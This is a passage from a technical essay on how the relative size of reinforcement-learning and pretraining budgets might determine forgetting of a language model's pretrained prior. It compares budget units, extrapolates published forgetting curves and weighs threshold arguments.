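| Qi and colleagues: accuracy on general tests | Tokens of mathematical text | 2–50 billion, after 160 billion of pretraining | Gradual decline; no formula |
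| Han and colleagues: rise in loss on old domains | Tokens of new text | 40–160 million; 6.9B and 12B models | Still rising; no formula |

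## Expressing a reinforcement-learning budget in the units of a forgetting curve

The LoRA curve plots forgetting against update steps, and the Apple curve plots it against unique tokens in the fine-tuning set. People who argue about RL usually measure compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP) or GPU-hours. These units have no fixed conversion rate, so the budget ratio for a single training run can change by orders of magnitude depending on the unit.

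Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then runs RL on 1 million trajectories. A trajectory is everything the model writes in one attempt at a task, here 10,000 tokens. Each trajectory gets a yes/no reward, and each update step uses 1,024 trajectories.

### One run, several budget ratios

Let N be the number of parameters that process each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much, so pretraining takes roughly 6N per token. RL takes 2N to sample a token and 6N to train on it, or 8N in total. The invented run therefore uses 8 × 10¹⁰ N FLOP, compared with 6 × 10¹³ N for pretraining, a budget ratio of 0.0013.

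The 8N figure depends on the training recipe. A KL penalty needs the probabilities that a frozen reference model gives to the same tokens, which adds a forward pass and brings the total to 10N. Taking four gradient steps on each batch brings it to 26N without the penalty. GPU time isn't proportional to these totals, because a model samples its tokens one after another and the GPU spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, points out that sampling a token therefore takes much more GPU time than reading one.

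The ratio in tokens is 10 billion to 10 trillion, or 0.001. This is close to the FLOP ratio because the FLOPs per token differ by only a third.

Unique tokens (D) are harder to count, because the Apple formula assumes a fixed dataset and RL doesn't have one. If every token the model writes counts as new data, D is 10 billion, about 330 times the largest fine-tuning set in the Apple experiments. If only the text that the developer supplies counts, then with eight trajectories per prompt and 500 tokens in each prompt, D is 62.5 million, about twice that largest set. Neither number means what D meant in the fits, where a larger dataset let a model train longer before it overfitted. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes RL that never trains on the same prompt twice, so those runs have no comparable stopping point.

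The invented run has fewer than four times as many update steps as the LoRA experiments (977 against 260), but it processes about 2,300 times as many tokens as the longest LoRA run. Each of its steps processes 10 million tokens, while a LoRA step processed at most 16,384. The budget ratio in steps also depends on the pretraining batch. If pretraining used 10 million tokens per step, it took a million steps and the ratio is 0.001; if it used 100 million, the ratio is 0.01. A developer can also double the number of RL steps by halving the batch, without generating any more text.

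The last unit is the bit of reward. A yes/no reward conveys at most one bit, so the invented run supplies at most 1 million bits. Pretraining supplies about 30 trillion bits, at an estimated 3 bits per token (explained below).

| Unit | RL | Pretraining | Budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 977 | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁰ N | 6 × 10¹³ N | 0.0013 |
| Tokens processed | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 0.001 |
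| Tokens in the supplied prompts | 62.5 million | 10 trillion | 0.000006 |
| Bits | at most 1 million | about 30 trillion | at most 0.00000003 |

The ratio in FLOPs is about 40,000 times the ratio in bits, so the two would reach a given threshold, such as 1, at very different points.

### The RL budgets that developers have disclosed

Public statements about RL budgets compare amounts of compute and rarely give absolute numbers. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) states that the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using over ten times more compute than before, and that new infrastructure and algorithms made training six times as compute-efficient. These claims suggest that the ratio of RL to pretraining compute was near 1, but the announcement gives no FLOP or token count for either stage.

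The tenfold figure also appears in other comparisons. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World reports that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Both claims may be true, but neither compares RL with pretraining, so neither gives a budget ratio.

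Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reports that RL was scaled twenty times further than for its previous coding model, Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning, so the ratio for RL alone could be lower. If almost all of the compute was RL at 8N per token, a FLOP ratio of 1 would correspond to a token ratio of 0.75.

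Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the compute for the model, released in May 2026, to "additional training and RL". The model starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot. If the other 15% is the compute that went into Kimi K2.5, later training used about 5.7 times as much as the original. That is an upper limit for RL, because the 85% also covers other training. The earlier Composer 2, built on the same checkpoint, went through continued pretraining on mostly code before RL. A forgetting curve for supervised training might apply directly to that stage, but the published percentage doesn't separate it from RL. Cursor also says it is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, but the announcement doesn't give RL's share.

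Compute parity would make the invented run 750 times larger, with 750 million trajectories, 7.5 trillion tokens and, at the same batch size, about 730,000 update steps. The run would be 250,000 times the size of the largest Apple dataset and have 2,800 times as many steps as the longest LoRA run. The rewards would supply at most 750 million bits, still only one part in 40,000 of the pretraining figure.

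### How much a bit of reward counts for

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that RL provides too little information, comparing how many bits each stage of training offers per unit of compute. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The next token supplies about 11 bits once a model knows how common each token is, and about 3 for most of pretraining, when context makes the text fairly predictable.

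Ord checks this against rough figures for GPT-4, which he assumes has 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. The parameters could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token. This agreement makes 3 bits per token plausible, but does not show that the model stored that much.

In RL on checkable tasks, the model writes a whole trajectory before it receives a single success-or-failure signal. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used about 12,000 reasoning tokens per problem on a mathematics competition in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. At one bit per 10,000 tokens, RL provides 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that each attempt takes a million output tokens, which gives a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that the shift to RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between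 1,000 and 1,000,000.

One bit per trajectory is a maximum. If a model succeeds with probability p, the expected information in a yes/no reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is 1 bit when the probability of success p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. If the model in the invented example already solved 99% of its tasks, the million rewards would carry about 81,000 bits, while the tokens, FLOP and steps would stay the same.

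Ord cautions that the calculation gives only a ceiling on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less in either pretraining or RL. Developers can also score partial success, which raises the limit above one bit. And information differs in value, since knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded matters more to that task than knowing the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite the limit because it teaches a few skills deeply, while pretraining teaches broadly.

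*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the bit count but disputes its importance. RL can improve performance on a task in as few as ten update steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. Supervised training on a model's own successful answers has a loss at every token, so by the bit count it should beat RL easily. The essay says it does worse in practice because most of the information in next-token prediction is irrelevant to succeeding at the task and acts as noise, while the reward concerns only success. RL's few bits are enough because pretraining has already brought the model close to a solution.

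The same essay predicts that RL will barely change or slightly degrade performance on the other tasks learned in pretraining. That would leave the pretrained prior mostly intact, but the prediction is part of a speculative theory, and the essay reports no measurement of forgetting.

A comment in the LessWrong discussion *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* agrees that almost all the bits in a model come from pretraining, but suggests that RL mostly modifies higher-level features such as general reasoning, goals and dispositions, which may take very few bits to specify. If this is right, RL could contribute far fewer bits than pretraining and still change a model's conduct a lot, by altering a few dispositions while leaving millions of facts intact.

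There is also a mathematical reason not to use bits to predict forgetting. If all the random choices in sampling are fixed, each sequence of rewards leads to exactly one final model. A run with k yes/no rewards can therefore end in at most 2ᵏ different models, but any of them could be very far from the base model. In the earlier example with two answers, a reward for "yes" gives the model one bit of information about which answer scores, and further training on that bit can keep raising the forward KL long after the reward has stopped providing information.

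### Returns on compute, and Epoch's reply

In a related claim about performance, Ord estimates that RL needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when the model answers questions. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, responds to this estimate but doesn't address the count of bits.

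The estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Using a hundred times more compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using a hundred times more compute for RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, which is roughly half the slope on a logarithmic axis.

Epoch agrees that much of the benefit of RL comes from helping models use longer reasoning well. But it objects that the charts have only a few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one comparison at much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. Epoch also thinks OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently in the early runs, when RL was a small part of the total cost.

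These objections about capability also matter for forgetting curves. If a better algorithm can double the capability gain from the same increase in compute, the same FLOP may change two models by different amounts. A forgetting curve plotted against RL FLOP would then need refitting whenever the algorithm changed. xAI's sixfold gain in training efficiency within one model generation suggests that this would happen often.

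### Counting scored events

A simpler argument counts the occasions on which training scores the model. Suppose pretraining gives one score per pass through the network, and RL gives one score per thousand passes, because the model has to write a whole answer first. Let f be the fraction of all passes that go to RL and L the number of passes per RL score. The two stages supply equal numbers of scores when

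$$\frac{f}{L} = 1 - f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{L}{L+1}.$$

With L = 1,000, f is 99.9%. On this reasoning, RL would shape a model as much as pretraining did only once it made up 99.9% of training, a budget ratio of 1,000 in passes. Grok 4 and the Composer models would be far from that point. Counting each pretraining token as a separate score raises f further. With the 10,000-token trajectories of the invented example, f becomes 99.99%.

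The argument assumes that every scored event shapes a model equally. This is doubtful partly because the policy gradient formula applies a single reward to every token the model wrote, so one reward on a 10,000-token trajectory changes the weights through 10,000 positions. These gradients carry less information by Ord's count, but the amount that a learner with limited computing power can use may not fall by nearly as much. Forgetting depends on how training moves the weights, so the gradient through every token matters more for forgetting than the number of rewards.

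The other reason is that finished models differ visibly in persona and code better than one would expect from imitating the training text. Post-training therefore seems to have had a large effect long before it reached 99.9%. Personas are weaker evidence than they seem, because Christian and colleagues traced some value differences between models to pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning also shapes how an assistant speaks. Coding skill is more direct evidence of RL's effect. Together, these observations make 99.9% a poor estimate of when RL starts to matter, though we can't derive a better one from them.

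### KL divergence as a common unit

Steps, tokens, FLOP and bits measure what a developer puts into training, while KL divergence from the base model measures how far the outputs have moved. A forward KL of 0.1 nats on a given body of text means the same thing after supervised fine-tuning as after RL, so comparing the two doesn't require converting between supervised tokens and RL tokens. Whether KL also predicts losses on other tests is a separate question, and on-policy data has a large bearing on it.

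Feng and colleagues used the accumulated size of updates to time their replay, but parameter movement is a poor unit for an RL budget. In a large model, a small change in the parameters can be a large change in the policy, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes. Cursor reports that the compressed change at each RL step takes up only a handful of gigabytes in a model with about a trillion parameters, but that size does not indicate how much the model's behaviour changed.

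Developers can estimate reverse KL from the text that RL already produces. If q is the trained model, p the reference model and r(x) = p(x)/q(x), then reverse KL is the average of −log r(x) over samples from q. Many open-source programs instead average (r − 1) − log r. The extra r − 1 term averages to zero, because r averages 1 under q, and it reduces noise when the two models are close. When they are far apart, r is occasionally enormous and the estimate becomes very unreliable. Cursor therefore uses plain −log r, and a developer measuring a large drift from the base model has to do the same.

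A KL figure also needs a stated direction, the text it was measured on, and the number of tokens it covers. An average of 0.01 nats per token is small, but over a 10,000-token trajectory it adds up to 100 nats. The LoRA curve reports forward KL (plus a constant) per token on encyclopedia articles, whereas RL programs usually track reverse KL on the model's own answers to training tasks. A long coding run could produce a large reverse KL on coding problems but almost no change on encyclopedia text, which is all the LoRA curve measures.

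Even with a consistent definition, KL is a result of training, and a developer who is planning a run knows only its budget. Using KL as the unit therefore takes a separate law that predicts KL from the budget. A standard approximation for small changes shows why token counts alone can't supply it. If training moves the parameters by Δθ, then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

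where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's outputs respond to movement in each direction. If n update steps all push the same way, Δθ grows in proportion to n and KL grows as n². If the steps point in random directions, Δθ grows as the square root of n and KL grows as n. Suppose that each of the 977 steps in the invented run would produce a KL of 10⁻⁷ nats by itself. The total would be about 0.0001 nats with random directions and 0.1 with aligned ones, a thousandfold difference at the same budget in every unit in the table.

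A usable law would have to include the number of steps, the learning rate, the batch size, the share of trajectories that succeed, and the coefficient λ of any KL penalty. The fits to supervised training contain no rewards or KL penalty, so they can't supply these terms. Researchers would have to estimate them from RL runs of different lengths, measuring KL on the same text throughout.

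## What the fitted curves predict at reinforcement-learning budgets

No reliable rate exists for converting RL into supervised training, so this section assumes the simplest one, in which an RL update step causes as much forgetting as a supervised step and a token the model writes causes as much as a token of new text. The budgets come from the hypothetical run in the previous section, which has 977 update steps and 10 billion tokens. If RL got as much compute as pretraining, that run would have about 730,000 steps and 7.5 trillion tokens. Neither the LoRA paper nor the Apple paper makes predictions at such budgets, so the figures here are calculated from their published constants.

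### One curve levels off and the other keeps rising

For the smallest adapter in the LoRA experiments (rank 8, about 20 million trained parameters), the formula gives these cross-entropies to the base model, in nats:

| Update steps | OpenOrca | News |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 260 (end of the data) | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 977 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 730,000 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 | 1.08 |

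On OpenOrca, the formula predicts at most 0.27 nats of further forgetting after step 50, with about 59% of it occurring by step 260 and 78% by step 977. Making the run 750 times longer than 977 steps adds only 0.05 nats, and predicted forgetting at a million steps is still 0.98 nats. If the formula held for RL, a run at compute parity would do hardly more damage than the small run, and most of the damage would come in the first few hundred steps.

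The Apple formula gives very different results. The next table shows the predicted rise in pretraining loss for the largest model in that study, which has 1.27 billion parameters, when trained without replay. The values leave out the constant E, which would add 0.05 or 0.06 nats to each.

| New tokens | Wikipedia | arXiv papers | Old books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (end of the data) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
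| 10 billion | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| 7.5 trillion | 0.07 | 2.03 | 13.9 |

This model's pretraining used 100 billion tokens, so that row corresponds to a budget ratio of 1 in tokens. A rise of 0.56 nats means that the model's probability for the correct next token falls by a factor of 1.75 on geometric average.

The predictions here depend more on the choice of domain than on anything else. The three domains differ by at most 0.03 nats at 30 million tokens, but by a factor of 200 at 7.5 trillion. The predicted rise of 13.9 nats for old books can't be right. The models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats. A rise of 13.9 nats would leave the model far worse than that, which is hard to believe of any training on books. The power law for books must therefore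 bend somewhere between 30 million and 7.5 trillion tokens, but the fit doesn't show where.

The predictions also depend on how many of the run's tokens count as new data. If only the supplied prompts count, the invented run has 62.5 million new tokens and the arXiv prediction falls from 0.28 to 0.06 nats. At compute parity, it falls from 2.03 to 0.44 nats. Counting 160 times fewer tokens divides the prediction by only 4.6 in both cases because the exponent on the data is 0.30.

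The two formulas give different predictions because they make different assumptions about how much a model can still learn from later training. In the LoRA formula, the model eventually learns nothing more from the new data, so forgetting stops when learning does. In the Apple formula, more text always causes more drift, and ten times as much arXiv text doubles the rise, whatever the starting amount.

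RL could resemble either case, and the budget alone does not show which. When a model solves all its training tasks, every attempt earns the same reward, so the updates cancel and forgetting might level off as in the LoRA formula. If developers kept supplying harder tasks, the updates would continue, which is closer to the Apple formula.

### How far the predictions are from the data

The LoRA fit covers only a fivefold range of steps, and the Apple fit covers a hundredfold range of data. Measured in tokens, the parity run is about six orders of magnitude beyond the LoRA data and more than five beyond the Apple data. Even the smaller invented run is two and a half orders of magnitude beyond the Apple data.

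Both papers tested their formulas outside the fitted range, though over much shorter distances. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* fitted the constants only on models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens. The average error was 0.83% of the pretraining loss. An easier test, which held back only the largest model and the largest dataset, had an average error of 0.73%.

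This is a good result for the researchers' purpose of saving the cost of large fine-tuning runs, but it is weaker evidence that forgetting keeps growing. For the largest model on arXiv papers without replay, the formula predicts that forgetting grows by 0.024 nats between 3 and 30 million tokens, or 0.8% of the pretraining loss if that loss is around 3 nats. A formula that wrongly predicted no growth after 3 million tokens would therefore be off at 30 million by about as much as the average error in the test.

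*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* tests its LoRA fits by changing the training method in six further setups on OpenOrca. These include adapters of rank 1,000 and 2,500, full fine-tuning of about 6.5 billion parameters, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which rescales the network's internal signals and trains 1.1 million parameters. The straight line from fine-tuning loss to forgetting, which had fitted the original runs well, reached an R² of only 0.185 on these setups. The formula in parameters and steps still reached 0.871.

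The line failed because it underestimated how much models forgot, relative to what they had learned, with IA3 and with training the top three layers. This casts doubt on the ceiling, which depends on the same line. If the relationship between learning and forgetting can change under a different supervised method, it could also change under RL, which differs much more from the original setup. The formula in parameters and steps scored better, but that doesn't show that it holds for long runs. The new setups extended the number of trained parameters tenfold, but they ran for about as many steps as the original ones.

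*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) fits a formula for how well models handle long documents after continued pretraining. Fitted on four model sizes, the formula also predicted well for a fifth, which had more than three times as many parameters as the largest of the four and a token budget larger by the same factor. But one of its constants, the value that remains when model size and data grow without limit, came out negative. The formula predicts log-perplexity, an average loss per token that can't be below zero. The paper therefore calls the formula a finite-range empirical law and does not treat it as valid in the limit. The same description suits the Apple formula, given its result for old books.

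Models with much more pretraining also fall outside the fitted range. All the Apple models had about 100 tokens of pretraining per parameter. Marek and colleagues found that models pretrained on far more than that have little spare capacity and must overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. They took small models pretrained on both English and Spanish and trained them further on Spanish. A model with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English, but one with 17,000 could improve its Spanish only by losing English, even under a penalty that kept its outputs close to the base model's. They add that some small models, built to be cheap to run, are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The Apple constants probably underestimate forgetting in such models.

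### Why short runs don't determine the shape

A curve without a ceiling would fit the LoRA data almost as well as the published one. Between steps 50 and 260, the logarithmic curve

$$L_f(n) = 0.72 + 0.098\,\ln\frac{n}{50}$$

stays within about 0.01 nats of the fitted OpenOrca curve for rank 8. An R² of 0.96 leaves roughly that much scatter in the data, so the published runs could hardly tell the two apart. At 730,000 steps the logarithmic curve gives 1.66 nats and the published one 0.98. The logarithmic curve has no theory behind it, but neither does the floor that gives the published curve its ceiling. A modest experiment would separate them, since at step 977 they already differ by 0.09 nats (1.01 against 0.93).

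Researchers have had the same difficulty fitting curves to other kinds of learning. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews studies of how a model's error falls as its training set grows. In the most extensive of these studies, power laws often fitted well but were not always better than other formulas. With larger datasets, four different four-parameter formulas often did equally well, and which ones did best depended on how much of the curve the researchers had used for fitting.

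Formulas that fit the same data about equally well can predict very different limits. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same 117 measurements of pretraining loss on computer code. One, with an average error of 1.03%, predicts that the loss can never fall below about 0.22, while the other, with an average error of 0.82%, predicts that it can fall to zero. The smaller error favours the second prediction only slightly, because a formula with more adjustable constants tends to fit its own data better. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this point about its own formula, which has three more constants than the standard one, and judges formulas by how well they extrapolate.

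A saturating formula is especially hard to fit before the curve visibly bends. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) studies toy systems that accumulate rules over time. It compares formulas using a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra constants. On 213 short records of the systems' growth, the best formula was a plain power law in 16% of cases, a stretched exponential in 49% and a straight line in 22%. On all five records of at least 200 rounds, it was a power law with saturation. When that saturating formula was fitted to the short records, the constant that sets the saturation was indistinguishable from zero in the arithmetic system (−0.006, with a spread of 0.022), which reduces the formula to an ordinary power law. A plain power law even forecast the toy data better, despite having the wrong shape in the long run. The Apple formula's success at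 30 million tokens should therefore be treated with caution as evidence of growth at a trillion.

The shape also reveals little about the process that produced it. In a model that Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, analyses, a learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it occurs. If p_k is the probability of situation k, then after t trials the chance that the next situation is a familiar one is

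$$L(t) = 1 - \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)^t.$$

The same learner produces an exponential curve that levels off quickly when all situations are equally likely, and a power law when a few are common and very many are rare. Novikov concludes that a learner's internal structure cannot be inferred from an observed learning curve.

Something similar could happen with forgetting. If each piece of pretrained knowledge fades exponentially, but the pieces fade at very different rates, the total can look like a power law over any range that researchers can measure. Forgetting would still stop once the slowest-fading pieces had gone, so a measured power law is compatible with a ceiling on forgetting far outside the data.

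Extrapolation can also err in the opposite direction, because a forgetting curve that has levelled off can start to rise again. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language whose sentences come from a known hierarchy of grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The networks soon stopped using the missing rules almost entirely, but for much longer they could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt. The internal representations behind this ability stayed nearly unchanged at first and eroded only after orders of magnitude more steps.

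Different mechanisms seem to drive the two changes. The loss of behaviour follows a steady gradient, while the later erosion looks like accumulated noise. After t steps at learning rate η, the parameters therefore move in proportion to ηt in the first case and η√t in the second. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by varying the learning rate, finding that the time until the behaviour disappeared scaled as 1/η and the time until the representations eroded scaled as 1/η². A learning rate ten times lower would thus delay the fast change tenfold and the slow one a hundredfold. They also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down outputs that were already very unlikely. The behaviour stopped changing, but the representations eroded on the same schedule.

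A curve fitted to data that ends between the two changes would predict a permanent plateau. The slowdown that Feng and colleagues measured within 300 steps could be such a plateau. The separation between the two changes also occurs outside artificial grammar. Luo and colleagues pretrained a network on English and French, then continued training on English alone. The network stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to degrade only after about step 100. Until then, a little French text was enough for it to recover its French almost at once. Afterwards, relearning was much harder. In two small code models from Alibaba, they saw the same separation only in limited cases.

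Luo and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning and left RL to future work. The mechanism still matters for RL because rewarding a whole completion gives a noisy gradient, and the noise has more time to accumulate in long runs. If RL erodes representations this way, neither formula would predict it, since neither includes the learning rate or a second phase.

### What the vertical axis leaves out

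Even a correct extrapolation would predict a loss or a cross-entropy, not the model's conduct. A loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with values. Suppose that 1% of tokens depend on humanlike judgement, and that the model's loss rises by 5 nats on each of those and stays the same on the rest. The average rises by 0.05 nats, which is no more than the constant E. A model could also forget how to lay out bibliographies and have its average loss rise by far more than that, without any change in its values.

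A large estimate of forgetting can also mislead. The Apple researchers estimate that fine-tuning on arXiv papers undid up to 80% of the smaller models' pretraining progress, but this doesn't necessarily mean the models lost most of the prior. Improving the loss takes more and more compute as pretraining goes on, so a modest rise can undo the gains from a great deal of compute, and the rise doesn't show which parts of what the models had learned were forgotten.

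The choice of measure can also change the shape of the curve. In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, the use of missing rules fell almost to zero and stayed there, the loss on text written with those rules rose throughout, and the loss on text that only required understanding them stayed flat for a long time before rising. Fitting a formula to each measure would give different predictions for the same network. Novikov notes that scoring answers as right or wrong against a pass mark can turn an exponential curve into an S-shaped one, so steady forgetting could look like a sudden collapse.

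Fine-tuning can harm some abilities far more than others. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models before and after fine-tuning on legal and medical data. Its 28 benchmarks covered what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows formats and instructions. After instruction tuning on legal data, the Llama models lost 4.3% on knowledge and skills but 35.8% on the length of their answers. The Gemma models became 54.9% less willing to attempt tasks with incomplete instructions. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% on robustness across languages. Thede and colleagues caution that not every change is harmful, and shorter answers may suit lawyers. Tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did much less damage on average, though it still made the Llama models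 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests. In a smaller test with GRPO, an RL method, forgetting was similarly mild on average, but some models lost more of their ability to follow formats and keep track of a conversation.

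## Whether any curve implies a threshold ratio

A forgetting curve implies a threshold only if its behavior changes at a particular budget, such as at a kink, a turn from slow to fast growth, or a characteristic scale beyond which the formula behaves differently. Without such a change, forgetting can still grow until little of the pretrained prior remains, but no particular budget marks the point of loss.

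The threshold is a ratio only if this feature also moves in proportion to the amount of pretraining. If forgetting turned sharply upward after 10 billion tokens of later training, however long pretraining had lasted, the turning point would be a ratio of 0.01 for a model with 1 trillion pretraining tokens and 0.001 for one with 10 trillion. The developer would then need to track the number of later tokens and could ignore the ratio. The 99.9% estimate has no such feature either, because it equates two counts of scored events without measuring forgetting.

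### Power laws and the choice of a tolerance

Under a power law, multiplying the amount of later training by a given factor has the same proportional effect on forgetting at every budget, so no budget on the curve marks a threshold. On the arXiv curve, for instance, ten times as much text always doubles the forgetting.

A threshold appears only when someone decides how much loss is acceptable. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* shows what follows from that decision. Suppose a model with N parameters has c pretraining tokens per parameter, so that pretraining takes cN tokens and a budget ratio of r means rcN later tokens. Without replay, and leaving out the constant E, the rise in pretraining loss is

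$$A\,\frac{(rcN)^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}} = A\,c^{\beta}\,r^{\beta}\,N^{\beta-\alpha}.$$

Setting this equal to a tolerated loss Δ and solving for r gives

$$r^{*} = \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta}{A}\right)^{1/\beta} N^{(\alpha-\beta)/\beta}.$$

In all twelve domains α is larger than β, so the threshold r\* rises with model size. The exponent on N runs from 0.68 for mathematics problems to 4.3 for Wikipedia. The table uses c = 100, as in the Apple experiments, and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, or about a 10% fall in the model's typical probability for the correct next token.

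| Domain | Loss increase at r = 1, 1.27 billion parameters | Loss increase at r = 1, 1 trillion parameters | Threshold r\*, 1.27 billion parameters | Threshold r\*, 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.05 | 0.003 | 2,300 | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| arXiv | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 46 |
| GitHub | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.0007 | 0.2 |
| Old books | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

On these figures, a trillion-parameter model could train on an amount of arXiv text equal to its pretraining data and lose only 0.03 nats. But this calculation extends the formula to a model about 800 times larger than any in the experiments, and to 100 trillion later tokens when the largest fine-tuning set had 30 million. Such estimates are also unreliable because the published constants have only two decimal places. Rounding β alone could move the last Wikipedia threshold more than tenfold in either direction.

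The threshold depends almost as much on the chosen tolerance as on the domain. Accepting 0.2 nats instead of 0.1 multiplies the threshold by 2^(1/β), which is about 4 for old books, 10 for arXiv papers and 1,000 for Wikipedia. People who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about the threshold by orders of magnitude if they choose slightly different tolerances.

The dependence on pretraining is also partly an artefact of the formula, which includes the model's size but not its pretraining budget. Taken literally, the formula allows a model of a given size the same number of later tokens however long its pretraining was, so doubling pretraining would halve r\*. Current models are often far from 100 tokens per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, give 15 trillion pretraining tokens for Llama 3 8B, or about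 1,900 per parameter. The threshold for such a model would be one-nineteenth of what the formula gives at c = 100, if the extra pretraining made no difference to forgetting, which the Apple runs could not test.

### Saturating curves

The LoRA formula does contain a scale, the constant b_f, which is a number of update steps and helps determine how quickly the curve approaches its ceiling. For the smallest adapter, the formula predicts that half of the forgetting after step 50 happens by about step 180 on OpenOrca and step 220 on news.

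These figures are in steps, and no term in the formula connects them to pretraining. According to Springer and colleagues, pretraining the starting model, Llama 2 7B, took 1.8 trillion tokens. The run processed at most 3 million tokens in 180 steps, so the budget ratio was less than two millionths. If Llama 2 had received ten times as much pretraining, the formula would still put the halfway point at step 180, but the ratio would be ten times smaller.

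Forgetting also slows down after the bend at step 180, so each further step erodes the prior less. The curve would have to show forgetting speeding up to support a warning that RL training past some threshold loses the prior.

Even when measured in steps, such a scale depends on the learning rate as well as the model. In experiments on small models, Marek and colleagues found that once the fine-tuning learning rate was low, lowering it further lengthened runs in inverse proportion but did not reduce forgetting any further. A halfway point at step 180 could therefore move to step 360 at half the learning rate, with the same final model. The late erosion of representations that Luo and colleagues observed is a better candidate for a threshold, because forgetting speeds up there. However, its onset also depends on the learning rate, and they did not link it to the amount of pretraining.

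### The elasticity theorem

Neither fitted formula predicts that the prior lasts longer when the model has seen more pretraining text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory that does. The paper calls the effect elasticity, meaning that a model resists moving away from its pretrained distribution and returns towards it when later training disturbs what fine-tuning added.

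The theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Each dataset becomes a tree of binary tokens whose branches carry the probabilities of the possible responses, and a model of limited size captures the tree only down to some depth. When a model trains on several datasets together, its probability for a response x is an average weighted by their sizes:

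$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i(x)}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

In the theorem, D₁ is the large pretraining dataset, D₂ a much smaller alignment dataset and D₃ a still smaller dataset for later fine-tuning. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, it states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} > 0, \quad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} > 0,$$

when k is very large and l is close to zero. Here γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised compression rates, each calculated as the logarithm of the number of leaves in the tree minus the dataset's compression rate (its compressed length divided by its original length). The symbol Θ means that the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other.

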